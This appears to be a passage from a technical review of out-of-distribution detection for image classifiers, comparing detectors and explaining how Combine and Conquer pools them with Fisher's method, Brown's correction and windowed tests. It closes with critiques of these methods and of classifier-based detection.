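In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a property of the network that would predict which detectors work. They compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and on transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. On the convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less like the training images. On the transformers, most of the best scores measured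 how much of an image's features lies outside the main directions of the training data.

They relate this difference to neural collapse, a state in which the final features of each class cluster tightly around their average and the class averages line up with the weights of the last layer. Their convolutional networks were much closer to this state than their transformers were. Scores that compare an image with class averages tended to do better when collapse was stronger. The trajectory method also relies on class averages, so weaker collapse may partly explain its weaker result on ViT-B-16. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test the trajectory method, and the 2023 paper's transformer was trained from scratch on ImageNet.

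They then used eight measurements of collapse to choose a shortlist of detectors for a new network without any OOD images. They derived the selection rule from one convolutional design, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than when they used the strongest single detector everywhere. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, the shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same size. The measurements are therefore useful for choosing detectors across closely related convolutional networks, but they don't yet provide a general rule.

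How well a detector works depends on how the network was trained, even when the architecture stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. ReAct was at or near its best with the original recipe, probably because newer recipes change the large features that it clips. GRAM, a 2020 detector that uses correlations between features at many layers, was steadier, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points below its result on the original network.

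The same sensitivity may explain why two papers disagree about ReAct. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 26.6% for ReAct on a ResNet-50, far worse than chance, while the 2023 paper reported 93.0% on OOD datasets with the same names. On RegNet, another convolutional network, *Prototype Fusion* reports 92.9% for ReAct. Outperforming ReAct on one ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence about other versions of the same network.

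Like the trajectory method, their own detector compares an image with class averages at several layers, but it uses only the angle between the vectors, takes the best-matching class at each layer and averages the results. Equal weights worked better than weights favouring early, middle or late layers. On the ResNet-50 where ReAct failed, this detector had an AUROC of 87.0%. So a simple rule for merging the layers' scores can work without OOD images or the reference curve's weights.

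For pretrained vision encoders, the benefit of using more layers varies too. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that replacing the final layer with any single intermediate one brought small, inconsistent gains at best. De la Jara and colleagues tested 38 encoders on four benchmarks and found that trajectories improved a strong final-layer detector in 131 of 152 combinations. The size of the gain depended on the encoder and the detector. With a nearest-neighbour detector, the share of OOD images missed fell by 21 percentage points for one 12-block transformer and by 10 for another, but rose slightly for Swin-B, a third transformer.

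The type of image also matters. Krumpl and colleagues built the detector PRISM to avoid fitted layer weights. It joins the features of several layers into one vector and models that vector using only in-distribution data. On medical images, its average AUROC was 94.9%, compared with 84.1% for a Mahalanobis detector that used only the penultimate layer. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, PRISM scored 90.0% and the Mahalanobis detector 89.9%.

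## Combining many detectors into one test

No detector described so far is best on every network and every kind of image, and a user with no OOD images cannot tell in advance which one to trust. *Combine and Conquer* avoids the choice by running many detectors on the same image and merging their results. Dadalto and colleagues argue that different detectors make their worst mistakes on different inputs, so when one fails badly, some others probably will not.

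*Combine and Conquer* uses methods from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines the results of separate studies. Suppose three small trials of a drug give p-values of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20. None is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but three results in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them. In the paper, each detector corresponds to a trial, and the null hypothesis is that the image is in-distribution.

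Dadalto and colleagues believe they were the first to use meta-analysis for OOD detection, though parts of the idea are older. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) combined complementary tests for shifts in a dataset, and *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* merged two tests of a generative model with the same formula that *Combine and Conquer* uses. The newer step was combining a large collection of existing detectors for one classifier.

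### From scores to one statistic

Raw scores are hard to add up because their ranges and the shapes of their distributions differ. A softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, while an energy score can be −11. Subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts the scores on a common scale but doesn't remove skew from their distributions.

Dadalto and colleagues use ranks instead. They run each detector on a reference set of held-out in-distribution images. A new image's p-value for a detector is the share of reference images that score as low or lower. If 60 of 1,000 reference images do, the p-value is 0.06. The p-values of in-distribution images spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores.

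Fisher's method then merges the p-values from k detectors into one statistic:

−2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k)

Low p-values make the statistic large. If the k detectors were independent, the statistic for in-distribution images would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For three detectors, its mean would be 6, and 5% of in-distribution images would exceed 12.59. An image with p-values of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20 gets contributions of 5.63, 4.61 and 3.22, for a total of about 13.45. The combined test flags this image at the 5% level, although no single detector would.

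Because of the logarithm, the smallest p-value counts most. P-values of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5 give a statistic of 16.59, which is more suspicious than 13.45 even though the average p-value is higher (0.33 against 0.12). This fits the argument for pooling, since a strong signal from one detector can outweigh the lack of one from two others.

The method is also sensitive to the size of the reference set. With 1,000 reference images, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.001. An image that scores below all of them on one detector gets a p-value of 0 and an infinite statistic, regardless of its scores on the other detectors. The published formula sets no minimum p-value to prevent this, so a working version needs one. A common fix is to count the new image as a member of the reference set.

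### Allowing for correlation

The detectors' scores are not independent, because they are all computed from the same image using the same network. An odd but in-distribution photograph may get a low score from most of the detectors at once, so large combined statistics occur more often than the chi-squared distribution predicts. In the extreme case of three copies of one detector, a threshold of 12.59 would flag 12% of in-distribution images instead of 5%.

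Dadalto and colleagues handle this with a correction that the statistician Morton Brown published in 1975. They compute the statistic for every reference image and take its mean M and variance V. They then replace the original curve with a chi-squared curve that has k′ degrees of freedom and is stretched by a factor c, choosing the two numbers so that the mean and variance match:

c = V / (2M) and k′ = 2M² / V

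For three independent detectors, M is 6 and V is 12, so c is 1, k′ is 6 and the correction has no effect. If correlation doubles the variance to 24, c becomes 2, k′ becomes 3 and the 5% threshold rises to 15.63. The image with a statistic of 13.45 now passes, because its combined p-value has risen from 3.6% to 8.1%. With three copies of one detector, the threshold is 17.97, which the statistic reaches exactly when the shared p-value is 0.05, so the test gives the same result as a single detector.

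Brown's correction changes the threshold but not the order in which the statistic ranks images, so the AUROC stays the same. A user could instead set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the reference images' statistics, but the correction also converts any value of the statistic into an approximate false-alarm probability.

The inequality in the paper's decision rule (equation 11) appears to be reversed. The rule flags an image when the cumulative probability of its statistic is at most α, where α is the desired true positive rate, such as 0.95. But OOD images have low p-values and therefore large statistics, whose cumulative probabilities are close to 1. With three independent detectors, the printed rule would flag an image whose p-values are all 0.5 (cumulative probability 34%) and accept one whose p-values are all 0.001 (above 99.9%). The derivation requires flagging an image when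 the cumulative probability exceeds α. This is probably a misprint that didn't affect the experiments, because ranking images backwards would have turned the reported AUROC of 89.8% into 10.2%.

### Results on single images

The main test pooled 14 detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, including Igeood, ReAct, energy and maximum softmax probability. It used eight OOD datasets, cleaned of images that belong to ImageNet classes to avoid the honeycomb problem described above. Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 89.8%. The best single detector, MaxCos, reached 88.4% using the cosine similarity between an image's features and the classes. The 14 detectors averaged 83.7%, roughly what a user could expect from picking one at random.

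The pooled test beat every individual detector on four of the eight datasets and lost to the best one on the other four. Its main advantage is that it never lost by much. In the table, the "largest shortfall" is the most that a method's AUROC fell below the best individual detector's on any dataset. RMD is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that also accounts for an image's distance from the training data as a whole.

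| Method | Average AUROC, ResNet-50 | Largest shortfall, ResNet-50 | Average AUROC, ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 89.8% | 2.7 points | 96.1% |
| MaxCos | 88.4% | 8.6 points | 94.9% |
| ReAct | 87.4% | 7.6 points | 95.9% |
| RMD | 83.5% | 15.7 points | 96.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.6% | 35.8 points | 96.8% |

Among single detectors, ReAct had the smallest worst-case shortfall, at 7.6 points. The last column shows that performance also varied across networks. The Mahalanobis detector was the best on ViT-L-16, a large transformer, where it beat the pool by 0.7 points, but it was the worst of the 14 on ResNet-50, about 20 points behind the pool.

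Pooling helped less with near-OOD images. On SSB-Hard, whose classes are semantically close to ImageNet's, Fisher's method scored 75.8% and RMD scored 78.2%. But a user would have needed to know what kind of images to expect in order to choose RMD, since it came thirteenth of 14 on Places, a set of scenes. MaxCos, the best detector on average, came tenth on SSB-Hard.

Pooling the scores accounts for more of the gain than using p-values does. Fisher's method beat MaxCos by 1.4 points, but a plain mean of the standardised scores reached 89.3%, which was already 0.9 points better than MaxCos. Dadalto and colleagues nevertheless describe simple statistics as inadequate for combining such varied scores. Other simple rules did worse than MaxCos alone, with the lowest standardised score giving 87.4% and the highest giving 86.7%.

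### Choosing fewer detectors

Dadalto and colleagues also tried every subset of the 14 detectors. The best four were GradNorm, ReAct, MaxCos and RMD, with an average AUROC of 91.4%. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, was the second-worst detector on its own, so a weak detector can still be useful if it detects inputs that the others miss. On SSB-Hard, the best four were maximum softmax probability, GradNorm, ReAct and RMD, which together reached 79.7%, beating RMD alone.

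They found these groups by using labels marking which test images are OOD. There are 1,001 ways to choose four detectors from 14, and the highest score among so many will be partly luck. The best group also changed with the dataset, so 91.4% indicates what a good choice could achieve, not what a user would get. Larger subsets did better on average and in the worst case, which supports combining all the detectors when no labels are available. *MetaOOD* (2025) instead tries to select a suitable detector automatically without such labels.

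Rakotoarivony's *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines a few hand-picked recent detectors by multiplying their scores instead of converting them to p-values. One factor doubles the result when the class with the largest logit is also the class with the nearest average. With a transformer, the two classes matched for 90% of ImageNet images but only 43% of images from iNaturalist and Textures.

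Multiplying scores ranks images in the same order as adding their logarithms, so this ensemble works much like Fisher's method, but with raw scores instead of p-values. As a result, the detectors whose scores vary most on a logarithmic scale have the most influence, and the user cannot set a threshold from a standard distribution.

Rakotoarivony gives a proof that supports multiplying scores. It concerns a score's gap, which is its average on in-distribution images minus its average on OOD images. If two scores vary together at least as strongly on in-distribution images as on OOD ones, then, after suitable rescaling, the gap of their product is at least as large as the gap of either score.

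A larger gap does not guarantee better detection, though. Suppose one score separates the images perfectly, giving 2 to every in-distribution image and 1 to every OOD image, while another gives 1 or 10 with equal probability to both kinds. These scores satisfy the proof's conditions, and multiplying them raises the gap from 1 to 5.5. But the products are 2 or 20 for in-distribution images and 1 or 10 for OOD images, so the AUROC falls from 100% to 75%.

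The case for the ensemble therefore rests on its experiments. On BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the ensemble missed 27.6% of OOD images at 95% TPR, compared with 33.2% for the best single method. On a transformer, its lead was only one point (26.1% against 27.1%), and adding another detector, GEN, raised its miss rate there to 29.8%. Rakotoarivony's explanation is that a detector with no new information can break the proof's assumption about how scores vary together.

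Rakotoarivony did not compare the ensemble with *Combine and Conquer*, and the two papers use different networks and datasets, so their figures do not show which way of combining detectors is better. Rakotoarivony also acknowledges that the usual evaluation protocol relies on test data. However, the ensemble's results changed little across a wide range of settings, and it did well on datasets kept out of the tuning.

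### Windows and streams

To test a window of images for a shift, Dadalto and colleagues compute the combined statistic for each image and use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare these values with those of 1,000 reference images. For every possible value, the test calculates the share of each group at or below that value, and its result is the largest difference between the two shares.

Suppose a window has three images, and each has a higher statistic than 90% of the reference images. At least 90% of the reference images, and none of the window's images, then have statistics below the lowest of the three, so the result is at least 0.9. If the three images fall at the 30th, 60th and 90th percentiles, the result is 0.3. A large difference is evidence of a shift, so the paper's printed rule, which flags small differences, again seems to be reversed. The test measures differences in either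 direction, so it also reacts to a window of unusually easy images.

With windows of three, Fisher's method had an AUROC of 95.7% on OpenImage-O, a collection of photographs of new classes. MaxCos reached 95.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in forms such as cartoons, origami and tattoos, Fisher's method reached 94.3%, while the best single detectors reached 92.2%. This shift lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet images to 36.2%, even when the model could choose only among the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

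The combining rule mattered more for windows than for single images. Using only the highest of the 14 p-values gave 71.2% on ImageNet-R, 23 points below Fisher's method.

When every image in a shifted window was OOD, windows of eight images were enough to separate shifted from normal windows perfectly in the OpenImage-O experiment. Real shifts may start with a few OOD images among many ordinary ones. Dadalto and colleagues also tested mixed windows and found detection harder.

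Operators want to know whether a classifier is getting worse, and their last experiment comes closest to testing this. They fed a ResNet-50 a stream of ImageNet images with gradually increasing corruption, such as noise, pixelation or compression. They moved a window of 64 images along the stream one image at a time, and at each position compared the average detection score with the classifier's accuracy, which the detector was not given. For Fisher's method, the correlation between score and accuracy averaged 0.96 across 19 kinds of corruption.

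Maximum softmax probability also reached 0.96, as did Doctor, the error detector from Piantanida's 2022 talk. Pooling therefore did not improve on these two detectors in this task, but it avoided the weaker results of some members, such as 0.81 for Mahalanobis. A high correlation is also fairly easy to achieve here, because accuracy falls steadily as the corruption grows and any score that also changes steadily will track it well. An operator cannot use the correlation to determine how far accuracy has fallen or at what score to raise an alarm.

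### Can pooling help if every detector reads the same classifier?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to detecting OOD images through a classifier at all. A classifier of cats and dogs only has to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs. An airplane may have some of the features that indicate a dog, and the classifier will then label it a dog with high confidence. Detectors that use features test whether those features are far from those of the training data, and detectors that use logits test whether the network's prediction is uncertain, but neither kind tests whether the image came from a different distribution.

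In one experiment, a network learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The features it then produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. Detectors that use logits can also mistake in-distribution images for OOD ones. For example, a network's predictions are uncertain for ImageNet photographs that show several objects, even though these photographs are in-distribution. Logit-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating them from OOD images.

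The objection also applies to pooling, because all 14 detectors in *Combine and Conquer* use the same ResNet-50. If a dog and a cat produce the same values in every part of the network the detectors use, every detector and any combination of them will give the two images the same score. This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which no calculation on the features can add information about an image's origin that the features have lost. Li and colleagues tried a small pool, adding the normalised scores of the Mahalanobis detector and maximum softmax probability. The sum helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes similar to ImageNet's.

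The best reply is that most detectors do not use all the information that the features still contain. Li and colleagues' own measurements support this. When they used OOD images to pick the most informative directions in the feature space, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for one OOD dataset were poor for others, so nobody can choose them in advance. But detectors weight the features in different ways, so combining them reduces the reliance on any one weighting. The combined test beat every one of its 14 detectors on half of the datasets, which would be unlikely if the detectors were redundant.

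This reply only applies to errors that a better use of the features could remove. To estimate the remaining error, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features from in-distribution and OOD images, and treated whatever it could not separate as irreducible. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this error, measured as one minus the linear classifier's AUROC, was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier or features from earlier layers might do better. Still, the objection is strongest for near-OOD images, and it is consistent with the pool's weak result on SSB-Hard.

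A pool can get past this limit by including detectors that use other networks. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) observe that a single classifier constrains detection, and they build an ensemble from conventional classifiers and CLIP, a model that can classify images from the names of the classes. The p-value method would work unchanged for such a mixture, because it needs only each detector's scores on in-distribution images. Dadalto and colleagues tested the method on several networks, but only combined detectors that used the same network.
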